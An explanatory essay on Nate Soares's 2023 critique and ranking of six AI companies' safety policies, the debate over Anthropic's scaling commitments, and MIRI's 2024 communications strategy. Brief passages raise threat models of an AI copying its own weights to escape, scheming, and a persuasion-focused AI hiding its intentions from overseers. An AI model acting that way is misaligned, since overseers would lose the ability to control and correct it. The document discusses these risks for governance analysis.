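# Nate Soares's 2023 assessment of AI company safety policies and MIRI's stance on crediting them

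## What the UK government asked of AI companies, and what Soares thought of the request

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, a meeting at Bletchley Park about the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Beforehand, the government asked leading AI companies to write down what they were doing about safety. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assessed both the request and the answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, published on 31 October. He thought most of the request was fine and some of it was not quite right, but that none of the answers came close to adequate.

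MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Its technical work has mainly been on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. By 2024, as Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter, the organisation had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. It had more hope for agreements between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. Soares moved from chief executive to president during this shift. Matthew Gray, who read the companies' answers more closely than Soares did, wrote part of the commentary.

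### The nine areas

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, made the request in September 2023. Six companies published on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Inflection, the seventh company on the list, came in late, and Soares and Gray did not review it. The answers, known as AI Safety Policies, covered nine areas:

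1. Responsible capability scaling: deciding in advance which risks would make the company slow down or pause.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming: testing models for dangerous abilities, and attacking them as an adversary would.
3. Model reporting and information sharing, with governments above all.
4. Security controls, including for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run it).
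5. A reporting structure for vulnerabilities that outsiders find.
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks.
7. Research on the risks that AI poses.
8. Preventing and monitoring misuse.
9. Controls and audits of training data.

The UK government published a longer companion document the same day, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which broke the nine areas into specific practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, who later scored the companies against these practices, counted 42. Some were demanding. A company should prepare to pause training if a model reached a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready. It should let independent evaluators test its models, including versions without the safety features. Before a large training run, it should explain to the authorities why the run was safe enough to carry out. But the government presented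 the practices as a menu and wrote that it was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination.

### RSPs, the RDP and safety levels

Anthropic already had a responsible scaling policy (RSP) to submit for the first area. An RSP is a company's published statement of which safeguards it will have in place before it builds or releases more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, helped develop the idea when it was still called ARC Evals. METR defines an RSP as specifying what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve. AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?* reproduces this definition.

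Anthropic (2023) published the first RSP on 19 September. It sorts models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, plainly poses no risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about bioweapons that is too unreliable to be of practical use. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level. An ASL-3 model either substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomous abilities. Each level requires one set of safeguards for possessing the model, mostly against theft, and another for deploying it.

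Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but it offered some guesses and promised a definition before it first trained an ASL-3 model, conceding that this meant building the airplane while flying it. The policy's central promise was to pause scaling or delay release whenever the company's ability to scale outpaced its ability to meet the next level's safeguards.

OpenAI had announced a counterpart, the Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP), but had not published it when Soares wrote. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI promised that the RDP would cover tests of dangerous capabilities, a range of protective actions and a governance structure. OpenAI told the UK government that it avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger. Anthropic's policy defines scaling to include algorithmic improvements, so the two companies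 disagree less than their wording suggests. OpenAI published the RDP that December as the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reports that OpenAI would grade each risk as low, medium, high or critical, release only models at medium or below, and stop developing any model whose risk it could not bring below critical.

### How Soares judged the nine areas

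Soares's verdicts all follow from his view that any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable level of risk, so no company can currently scale frontier systems responsibly. He expects that anyone who pays careful attention will eventually conclude that current methods do not scale safely to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at every strategically important task. He thinks building it safely would take very different methods, with systems whose workings people can understand. He has a faint hope that alignment will become tractable in the coming decades. In 2023 he wrote that models so dangerous that releasing their weights would almost guarantee human extinction could arrive in a few decades or "possibly next year".

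Soares states this view in the post but doesn't argue for it. The arguments are in MIRI's other work, such as a report by its researchers Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, who conclude that catastrophe is the default outcome of training powerful AI without fundamental advances. A reader who instead expects dangerous behaviour to appear early and be fixable will find the UK's nine areas a sensible programme and Soares's reaction rather grudging.

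Soares most favored the measures that would help a government monitor and contain what companies are doing. He thought reporting to government and securing model weights were both clearly good, though he wanted the government to add that the world cannot survive the open release of weights indefinitely. He thinks such releases, and the publication of algorithmic ideas, already do more harm than good because they increase the number of developers who would have to agree to slow down, leave clues that others can use to reconstruct a dangerous discovery, and encourage people to share results without thinking about where they lead. He also approved of watermarks, mainly because the machinery for tracing violations could later help a government find everyone who is building AI and check that they take basic precautions.

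Soares had no objection to a second group of requests. He said a channel for reporting vulnerabilities "doesn't hurt". He considered monitoring for misuse nice to have, but doubted that it does much against the risk of extinction. He thought controls on training data were fine but minor, and unlikely to matter for long.

Soares calls evals, the tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, at least harmless and sometimes useful. He writes that red teaming would be a central part of the technical work if humanity were in a position to solve alignment, but he thinks it mostly isn't, and his own goal is an indefinite pause. Anthropic treats a failed eval as showing which safeguards must be ready before training resumes. Soares values a failed eval chiefly because it might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner, and because testing might slow the race a little. A test that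 companies reliably pass after some extra work is therefore worth very little to him.

Soares liked the research area least. The government wanted companies to "identify and address the emerging risks" of frontier AI, and he objected to both verbs. Identifying risks sounded to him like more philosophising about AI, of which there was already plenty. Addressing them as they emerge suggested a company that watches its language models for bad behaviour, fixes what it finds and carries on. Fixing one behaviour at a time would not reveal whether the whole approach is unsafe. He would have preferred "technical AI alignment research", because researchers given that brief could conclude that an entire line of development must be abandoned. His criticism was of the government's wording. Gray thought OpenAI had answered the badly worded question surprisingly well, stating outright in its submission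 that current alignment techniques rely on human supervision and will not work for superintelligence.

### Reversing the default

Soares rejects the name "responsible capability scaling" but welcomes part of the content, since a company that writes down when it would pause has taken a first step towards not advancing at all. He objects that under an RSP the company keeps scaling unless a condition it has written down requires it to pause. He would feel a lot better if developers committed not to scale further unless they really needed to, and listed in advance what would count as needing to.

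The difference is clearest when the evidence is ambiguous. Imagine a company that has copied Anthropic's policy. It tests its model each time effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold, and it sets the tests to trigger while the model is still about a factor of six short of real danger. One test is a set of tasks that a model would need to master to survive and copy itself without human help. The threshold is 50 per cent, and the model scores 52. The engineers then notice that several of the tasks resemble exercises in the training data, so the score may overstate the model's ability.

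Anthropic's rule is a real constraint because it stops training. The company then works out whether the test was overly conservative. If it decides that the model is nowhere near the next level, it writes new tests, amends its policy with the board's approval and resumes training. If it decides that the model is close, it waits until it has defined the next level and put the safeguards for holding such a model in place. So the company resolves the doubt itself, when every week of delay costs it money. If the model had scored 48, training would have continued, even though that score may be just as wrong in the other direction.

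Under Soares's rule, the company has already paused training larger models when the result comes in. To resume, it would have to show that one of its listed needs had arisen. Neither a result of 52 nor one of 48 would show this, and nor would arguing about whether tasks were contaminated, so the company would stay paused while the danger was uncertain.

However, Soares leaves developers to fill in the list of needs, so a company could write "a less careful rival is about to overtake us" and go straight back to scaling. Anthropic's policy already has a similar clause, which lets the company loosen its restrictions substantially if, say, a rogue state is scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent and AI would help to stop it. The reversed default therefore requires somebody outside the company to decide what counts as a need. The closest practice on the government's list is justifying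 a training run to the authorities beforehand, but there the company has to argue that the run is safe enough, which is easier than arguing that anyone needs it.

### What governments should do first

Soares considered it useful to ask companies for policies, and much less important than five other things that governments should do:

1. Set thresholds for the computing power that companies may use, and more generally for the capabilities they may build.
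2. Centralise and monitor the chips.
3. Halt the development of better chips indefinitely.
4. Set up independent risk assessments.
5. Have a well-developed plan for what to do at the brink.

Soares deliberately left alignment research off the list because he doubts that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. He would rather see money go to other routes, such as emulating human brains in software or enhancing human cognition, while AI development stays halted.

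He wrote most about the fourth item. He argued that how a company behaves matters more than what it writes to a government, and that every company will say it is being careful enough. So he proposed that a panel of independent actuaries, who price risk for insurers, estimate how much danger each major developer poses. They would assess the risk separately from the potential benefits, whereas the government's document tells companies to consider a model's potential benefits as part of the risk assessment. Soares's complaint that independent risk assessment was "glaringly missing" is somewhat too broad, because the document does call for outside evaluators and independent audits. But those outsiders test models and check that a company follows its policy, while the company still estimates the danger it poses to everyone else.

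The panel's figures would help determine whether a developer may continue at all. In the theoretically pure version, they would set an "insurance premium" that the company pays immediately to the people it puts at risk. Soares gives no numbers, but if, for example, the panel put a company's chance of killing everyone at one in ten thousand per year, that would be 800,000 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. At a million dollars a life, the premium would be $800 billion a year, so even a risk that sounds small would lead to something much like a ban. Soares adds that a correct scheme would also hold money in trust for people who may exist later. Otherwise, people alive now could sell off future people's interests for a modest payment.

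The fifth item concerns a situation Soares expects to arise, in which the evals trigger, the leading companies announce that they cannot proceed safely, and small research groups turn out to be not far behind. Anthropic's policy commits the company to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, but that would not stop the small groups. Soares wanted governments to plan for the case in which people identify many risks and cannot fix them until long after the technology has become cheap and widespread. He had seen hardly anyone discuss this case.

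### Outside assessment by late 2026

Three years later, outsiders do assess the danger that AI companies pose, and METR has done more of this than anyone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of misalignment risk from the AI agents that developers use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It resembles the actuaries' panel more than anything METR has published since, because it covers several companies at once.

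METR's October 2026 review was smaller. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one part of the risk report that Anthropic had written in August. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of that report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions, which counts in favour of both. Still, Soares wanted actuaries so that the public would not have to take a company's word, and this review's only evidence was Anthropic's own report.

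METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive internal data but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

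Not everyone considers this independent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responded that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses, which METR itself acknowledges, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The staffing and the ties could improve. METR differs most from Soares's panel in its lack of authority, because the panel's estimates were supposed to help decide whether a company would be allowed to continue.

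The newest commitment is broader but, so far, less detailed. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that included independent audits, and on 3 December they agreed on dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company chooses its own auditor, whereas Soares wanted governments to set up a single panel. The commitments also don't require an estimate of the danger to the public that anyone could compare across companies or use to set a premium. A committee of each company's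 board will review whether the company has complied, if possible by 31 January 2027.

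## How Soares ranked six companies and failed them all

Soares failed all six companies, but he thought some of their AI Safety Policies were importantly better than others. These views are compatible because he judged the policies against an absolute standard and a much lower bar, and ranked them against each other.

Soares calls the absolute standard "basic sanity / minimal adequacy". A policy falls short of it if a company following that policy would still impose huge and unnecessary risks on civilisation. All six fell short, which was close to inevitable given his view that any progress towards smarter-than-human AI is currently too risky. A company could have passed only by promising not to build more capable systems, and none did.

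To clear the lower bar, a company must pay lip service to many of the right ideals and priorities. "Lip service" is faint praise here, since a company that describes the danger in public has at least stopped denying it. Soares thought that Anthropic and OpenAI cleared this bar, that Microsoft came close or perhaps just made it, and that DeepMind didn't. He doesn't say how Amazon and Meta did, but he ranked both far below Microsoft, so presumably they missed it too.

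Soares ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In a footnote to the copy of the post that MIRI published, he wrote that he would give every company an F, but that "some get a much higher F grade than others".

### Soares's reasons

Soares wrote that he had judged the policies "on a skim" and filled some of the gaps with what he knew about the companies. His reasons are therefore thin, especially for the companies lower on the list.

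Soares preferred Anthropic to OpenAI mainly because Anthropic's RSP seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined, more seriously, though he said he might have missed similar seriousness from OpenAI. The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI had not yet published its RDP. Gray rated the two companies about equal, and he and Soares agreed that a real comparison would mostly depend on the RDP.

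DeepMind's answers seemed "a lot worse" to Soares, who called them corporate platitudes with little content. He ranked Microsoft just behind and suggested that its close relationship with OpenAI might explain what was good in its answers. He put Amazon far below Microsoft, and Meta far below Amazon, without saying why, though Gray's notes on the two companies help a little. Gray describes Amazon as an experienced technology company that takes security seriously and wants to sell products. He writes that Meta believes in open source and was "fighting the brief at several points", meaning that it argued with the government's request instead of answering it. Meta's last place is consistent with Soares's view that releasing model weights already does more harm than good.

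Inflection's policy came too late for the ranking, but the UK government later added it to the official page, and Gray commented on it. He thought Inflection said the right things about red teaming and security, but he worried about its basic plan, which was to build a personal AI that would act as an adviser, teacher and companion for years or even decades. He feared that an AI specialised in human psychology and persuasion would be unusually good at hiding its intentions from the people overseeing it. He found no sign that Inflection planned any research on this.

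### What Gray's closer reading changed

In an earlier draft, Soares had ranked Microsoft above DeepMind. DeepMind seemed to him to be steering the discussion towards short-term worries about bias, while Microsoft seemed to be "throwing up less smoke and mirrors". Gray had read both texts more carefully and thought DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas.

Gray's main evidence was a passage in which DeepMind lists things that could go wrong with a model. The first item is misaligned or biased behaviour, which looks like the deflection Soares suspected, but the next is a model that helps someone assemble a bioweapon. Microsoft never mentions biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. Gray concluded that Microsoft wanted to keep hackers out of its servers and comply with the law, whereas DeepMind was considering that its product could help someone kill.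 DeepMind also mentioned bias elsewhere, but Gray read this as part of its claim that Google has long experience with such problems.

Gray did find DeepMind evasive about how it monitors the use of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. DeepMind wrote about using the logs to tally the benefits to researchers, but didn't discuss whether anyone checked them for users working on harmful proteins.

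Soares accepted Gray's argument and moved DeepMind slightly above Microsoft, though Gray puts it far above. The published post still says that Microsoft comes closer to the lip-service bar, perhaps because Soares updated the ranking without revisiting that passage. The middle of his list deserves less trust than the top and bottom, since Gray agreed with him about which two companies were best and which two were worst.

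Gray also pointed out that the policies cover two subjects that need different skills. One is security, such as stopping outsiders from stealing model weights. The other is safe deployment, which means not releasing something that goes rogue or that helps a customer do something catastrophic. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be thinking hardest about safe deployment, but he doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's, a difference that a single ranking doesn't show.

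Gray warned more broadly that such documents give a reader little to evaluate unless a company argues with the request or says something plainly foolish. His example was bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. He asked whether it matters if one company pays at most $15,000 and another at most $20,000, and whether a company that gave no figure offered more or less. He thought a meaningful evaluation would have to look at what the companies had done and said elsewhere, which is also why Soares's proposed panel of actuaries interested him.

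### How Anthropic got a B and an F

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had already scored the same documents more systematically, checking each company's answers against the government's 42 practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at Cambridge, published their review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*.

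Fifteen people took part, including researchers in alignment, forecasting, regulation and the security of language models. For each practice, they gave a company 2 points if its policy met the practice, 1 if it maybe did and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The reviewers then converted each company's total into a percentage and a letter grade.

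Anthropic's 82 per cent corresponds to 69 of 84 points. The 15 lost points could mean 15 practices rated "maybe", or seven failed and one rated "maybe". By the same arithmetic, DeepMind and Microsoft each got 63 points and OpenAI got 62, so OpenAI was behind the other two by one point, the equivalent of a single "maybe".

| Company | Soares's rank | Gray's rank | CFI score | CFI points (of 84) | CFI grade |
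|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1= | 82% | 69 | B |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1= | 74% | 62 | C |
| DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 75% | 63 | C |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | 75% | 63 | C |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 58% | 49 | E |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 48% | 40 | F |

Soares, Gray and CFI's reviewers all put Anthropic at or near the top and Amazon and Meta at the bottom. They disagreed most about OpenAI. Soares and Gray saw a large gap between OpenAI and DeepMind, while CFI's reviewers saw almost none. The reviewers marked OpenAI down because it had not yet published the RDP, so they couldn't tell whether it would set risk thresholds in advance or prepare for a pause. Gray gave OpenAI a lot of credit for admitting that current alignment methods won't work on superintelligence and for predicting what a solution would require, although he considered its plan to solve the problem in four years "wildly unrealistic".

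CFI's method allowed little of that kind of credit. Every practice was worth two points, and all six companies met the one on conducting research to advance AI safety. The reviewers called OpenAI's safety research excellent, but OpenAI earned no more than Meta on that practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded the practice too vaguely.

Points could also depend on how a company read the question. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data, not training data in general. Meta did well on research but lost points on securing model weights and preventing misuse, which are both hard to do after releasing the weights. No company met the standard for inviting outsiders to examine its training data or for preparing for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready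 to withdraw a model quickly.

Anthropic could get a B from CFI and an F from Soares because CFI's reviewers measured compliance with the government's request, while Soares measured danger. A company could earn all 84 of CFI's points and still fail with Soares for building more capable models, since the government's practices cover how to scale carefully and don't require companies to stop. Soares would have no objection to a company that gave up frontier development and never answered the government, though CFI would give it zero. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly allows for continued development, and its stated goal is to make it possible to use more dangerous models safely rather than to prohibit them.

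So CFI's percentages are useful for finding out which company answered which question, but they will mislead a reader who takes 82 per cent as a measure of how safe Anthropic is. Soares's F makes his view of the danger clear, but because he gave one to every company, only his ranking distinguishes them, and he based it on a skim.

### Did Anthropic promise to pause?

Soares also posted his assessment on the forum LessWrong, where readers argued about whether Anthropic deserved to come first. One reader thought it clearly did, because it had a concrete policy with evals and commitments. A critic replied that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had published something, but that people were making the RSP sound more concrete than it was.

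The critic quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had been making this case in another thread. Habryka argued that the RSP doesn't specify any conditions under which Anthropic would stop scaling. He said it lists safety measures that Anthropic must implement before it continues, and that Anthropic is confident it can implement them. He agreed that some of the measures were costly, but he couldn't imagine Anthropic wanting to continue and being unable to, which is what he would call a pause.

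According to the critic, Anthropic had to do three things before scaling past a model that triggered its ASL-3 evals:

1. Improve its security until criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense.
2. Be ready to run its evals at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute.
3. Publish a definition of ASL-4 and an account of how it would handle such models.

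The critic found the security requirement the most concrete and the ASL-4 requirement very loose. Anthropic could satisfy the ASL-4 requirement by writing that ASL-4 models can copy themselves in the wild, that it would align them with an improved version of its existing training method, and that its security would get even better. In a concrete commitment, Anthropic would name an open alignment problem that it had to solve first and say how anyone could verify the solution. For security, it might name the amount a state would have to spend to steal the model and have an independent group test this.

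A defender of the RSP had read it differently, as requiring Anthropic to pause if a model reached ASL-3 or seemed likely to with further scaling. Anthropic could resume once it had defined ASL-4 and met the security standard for ASL-3. It would never have to pause if it got the safeguards ready early enough, which the defender saw as an advantage because it rewards a company for preparing. The defender conceded that the ASL-4 part was still only a promise and predicted a controversy over whether Anthropic had got it right when the time came. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had similarly told Habryka that the security conditions could trigger a pause by themselves and that Anthropic had committed to developing further conditions by the time it reached ASL-3.

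Other evidence suggested that the promise had some force. The critic had become somewhat less sceptical because of a prediction market that put the chance of Anthropic pausing for at least a month over its security commitments at 35 per cent. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* praised the company for making one person responsible for ensuring it kept its commitments, and for committing to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which it would have little reason to do if it expected never to pause. (Vaniver disclosed having friends at Anthropic and a financial stake in OpenAI.)

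The two commenters eventually agreed on what Anthropic had promised. In the critic's summary, which the defender accepted as accurate, Anthropic had said that it would not scale past models that substantially increase the risk of misuse, if it could identify them, until it had better security and had published its plans for ASL-4. The defender still thought "concrete commitments" was a fair name for this, while the critic thought the name would mislead people who hadn't read the policy. I think the critic has the stronger case, because most people who hear that a company has committed to pause will imagine a danger that makes it stop, rather than a list of tasks that it sets itself and can finish.

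The critic's further objection applies to Soares's ranking as much as to CFI's. The critic wrote that asking who is doing better than whom can be useful, but for now is "mostly a distracting frame". Unless the policies became much better, the critic thought it reasonable to conclude that some were better than others, that the whole approach was insufficient, and that more people should work on government measures stricter than anything companies would agree to while racing each other. The critic quoted Soares's footnote about the F grades in support.

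The defender responded by discussing what the RSP required rather than defending rankings. When the critic later argued that developers should have to show that scaling is safe, the defender agreed that this was safer and probably appropriate, but worried that in practice a company might have to scale to produce the safety evidence it needs before it is allowed to scale.

### What became of the policies

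OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework promised to stop developing any model whose risk stayed critical. That came closer to the kind of stopping condition Soares wanted, although OpenAI grades the risk itself.

The other companies followed over the next two years. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including all six that Soares ranked. The lack of such a policy had accounted for most of the points that DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost in CFI's review. In the report's first version, from August 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. But a threshold commits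 a company to stop only if the company also promises to wait until the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic had made such a commitment, but changed it in later versions of its RSP. The original RSP covered "containment", including the risk that a model might escape by copying its own weights out of the company. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the revised policy covers only security against theft, and that it doesn't address models that escape or scheme, except to remark that autonomous replication may deserve attention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

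Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in early 2026, largely gives this up. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company has basically abandoned hard commitments and will instead make arguments that seem reasonable to it and decide whether the benefits exceed the risks. The commentary approves of the honesty and adds that Anthropic was already mostly deciding this way when it released the model Opus 4.6. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a more effective way to reduce risk. He also writes that neither version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

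In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also prefers honesty to commitments that a company won't follow. It values the risk reports and the roadmap that Anthropic now promises, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It fears that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Version 3 partly supports both sides of the LessWrong argument. The critic was right to doubt that Anthropic had bound itself to stop, since Anthropic could rewrite the promise and later did so. But Habryka's claim that the conditions could never force a pause looks too strong in hindsight. If it were true, Anthropic would have had little reason to drop the promise.

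## MIRI's 2024 communications strategy and how it was received

Soares wrote his assessment while MIRI was changing its strategy. In MIRI's January 2024 mission and strategy update, Malo Bourgon, who had succeeded him as chief executive, described three objectives that MIRI had adopted during 2023. Its policy work would try to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its communications would support this by explaining the danger to a broad audience. MIRI would also continue its research, but Bourgon expected this to be a lower priority than the other two.

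MIRI started in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and turned to the alignment problem around 2003. By the end of 2020, Soares considered its latest research push largely a failure. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in a *TIME* article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he rated every other plan lower.

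Lisa Thiergart, who led MIRI's technical governance team, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI was better at research than at public communication. She also expected more from technical arguments aimed at government advisers and decision makers inside the labs than from regulation in the next one to three years.

### Duleba's strategy

MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy on 29 May. Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, wrote it and gave the objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late. (MIRI does want humanity to build smarter-than-human systems someday, once people know how to do so safely.)

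Policymakers build coalitions by trading concessions, and Duleba feared that this would turn a law meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. She thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore wanted "to shatter" the Overton window, rather than shift it, the Overton window being the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme.

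MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly those with a background in national security, and the general public, whose demands elected politicians tend to follow. Duleba didn't expect to persuade most recognised AI experts and didn't think she had to. She still wanted to talk to highly technical readers, because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

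Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window and save up credibility. MIRI declined the advice for three reasons:

1. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach. Duleba wrote that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private and water the message down in public, so few people were speaking candidly.
2. Audiences are numb to ordinary political speech and know when someone is manipulating them.
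3. The measures MIRI wants are so large that a diluted message won't motivate anyone to take them. Duleba considered this probably the most important reason.

She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it to things in the short term, and that a team new to politics was probably making some mistakes.

MIRI's strategy also includes a smaller request, that governments and AI companies install an "off-switch". This means international controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that would be enough to halt dangerous AI development if governments later decide to. Bourgon had already named this as the best fallback if governments would not agree to a moratorium.

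### Does Soares's ranking fit the strategy?

The strategy contains no rule about praising or criticising companies. It doesn't grade them or discuss their safety policies, and the compromises Duleba warns about concern legislation. Anyone who describes MIRI as refusing on principle to credit a company is therefore inferring this from tone.

The strategy is mostly consistent with Soares's 2023 post. Soares and Duleba both state their verdicts in absolute terms. The off-switch also resembles what Soares liked best in the UK government's request, because he valued reporting to government and tracing AI-generated material largely as groundwork for later control. MIRI was evidently willing to ask for partial measures, at least when they made a shutdown easier.

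It is harder to say whether Soares's ranking fits MIRI's strategy. A senator who heard that Anthropic had the best policy of the six might draft a bill requiring every company to adopt it. All six could then keep building more capable models, so the bill would fail by Soares's standard and would be a good example of what Duleba feared. However, Soares believed his ranking, and leaving it out because of what a senator might do with it would have been the kind of calculating that Duleba says MIRI has given up.

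The two positions fit together most naturally if relative credit counts as candour when the speaker believes it and also gives the absolute verdict, as Soares did, and as compromise when the speaker drops the verdict to keep a company or a coalition friendly. MIRI didn't state this distinction. Duleba wrote only that MIRI tells the truth as it knows it, which permits a ranking without requiring one. Audience may also explain part of the difference. Soares was writing for people who would read a long commentary on nine areas of company policy, while Duleba planned mostly introductory material, where a comparison of six companies would be out of place.

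MIRI's staff have felt free to criticise companies. In Shapira's interview *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team discusses an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Stewart talks about the essay's "missing mood" and whether Amodei is moving the Overton window in the wrong direction.

### Was plain speaking a good plan?

Many readers who responded on LessWrong welcomed the strategy. One said that many US policymakers had heard they should fear AI because of bioweapons, but had never heard a clear argument about misalignment or AI takeover. A member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI said that the body's interim report called for off-switches but otherwise assumed that AI would not be a big deal any time soon.

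The harshest critic called the talk of breaking the Overton window "crazy talk". This reader argued that other groups play politics because nothing else works, and that people who sound like a doomsday cult will be ridiculed like one. They suggested starting with what people already dislike about AI, such as job losses and copyright infringement.

A milder critic asked why MIRI had overruled the experts who recommend caution. Duleba answered that most people recognise political speech and automatically discount it. The critic replied that those experts presumably know this too, and wanted to see that point weighed against the risks of backlash and polarisation. Another defender of the strategy said that slowly accumulating political capital suits some situations, but not one that needs unusually fast and drastic action from several countries at once. That answer is reasonable for somebody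 who shares MIRI's view of the danger, but the critic expected AI to develop more slowly and was less pessimistic, and so had good reason to prefer a less risky approach. The critic was also right that the costs Duleba lists are all ways MIRI might be ineffective, and that she doesn't discuss how it might do harm.

A reader of the January update had described one such harm. If alignment research appears to make progress in the next few years, real or not, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody listens to its other warnings. The damage could spread to everyone else who calls for a pause. Others replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That is a fair answer about MIRI's own reputation, but it doesn't address the harm to others who call for a pause.

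### Barnett's charge that MIRI makes no testable predictions

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett, the MIRI researcher) appreciated the honesty of the strategy but thought MIRI was wrong about the world. As he understood it, several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent unless there is a global pause. He put it below 20 per cent. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about events before the catastrophe, and said this makes their theories look unfalsifiable. He argued that if their model of AI justifies so much confidence, they should also be able to use it to make predictions that other people can check before the catastrophe.

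Some readers replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett answered that the chess comparison relies on unstated assumptions that there are two sides, that they are playing a zero-sum game, and that the AI wants to win it. Another reader added that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear next week, though not what colour it is. So a good theory of the outcome usually predicts at least something about the path.

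The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose views are a less extreme version of MIRI's, made the best reply. He argued that if MIRI and the optimists predict the same things until it is too late, neither side can be tested against the other, which is unfortunate for everybody but no reason to believe the optimists. He thought MIRI was better than the average intellectual at making specific predictions, though he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

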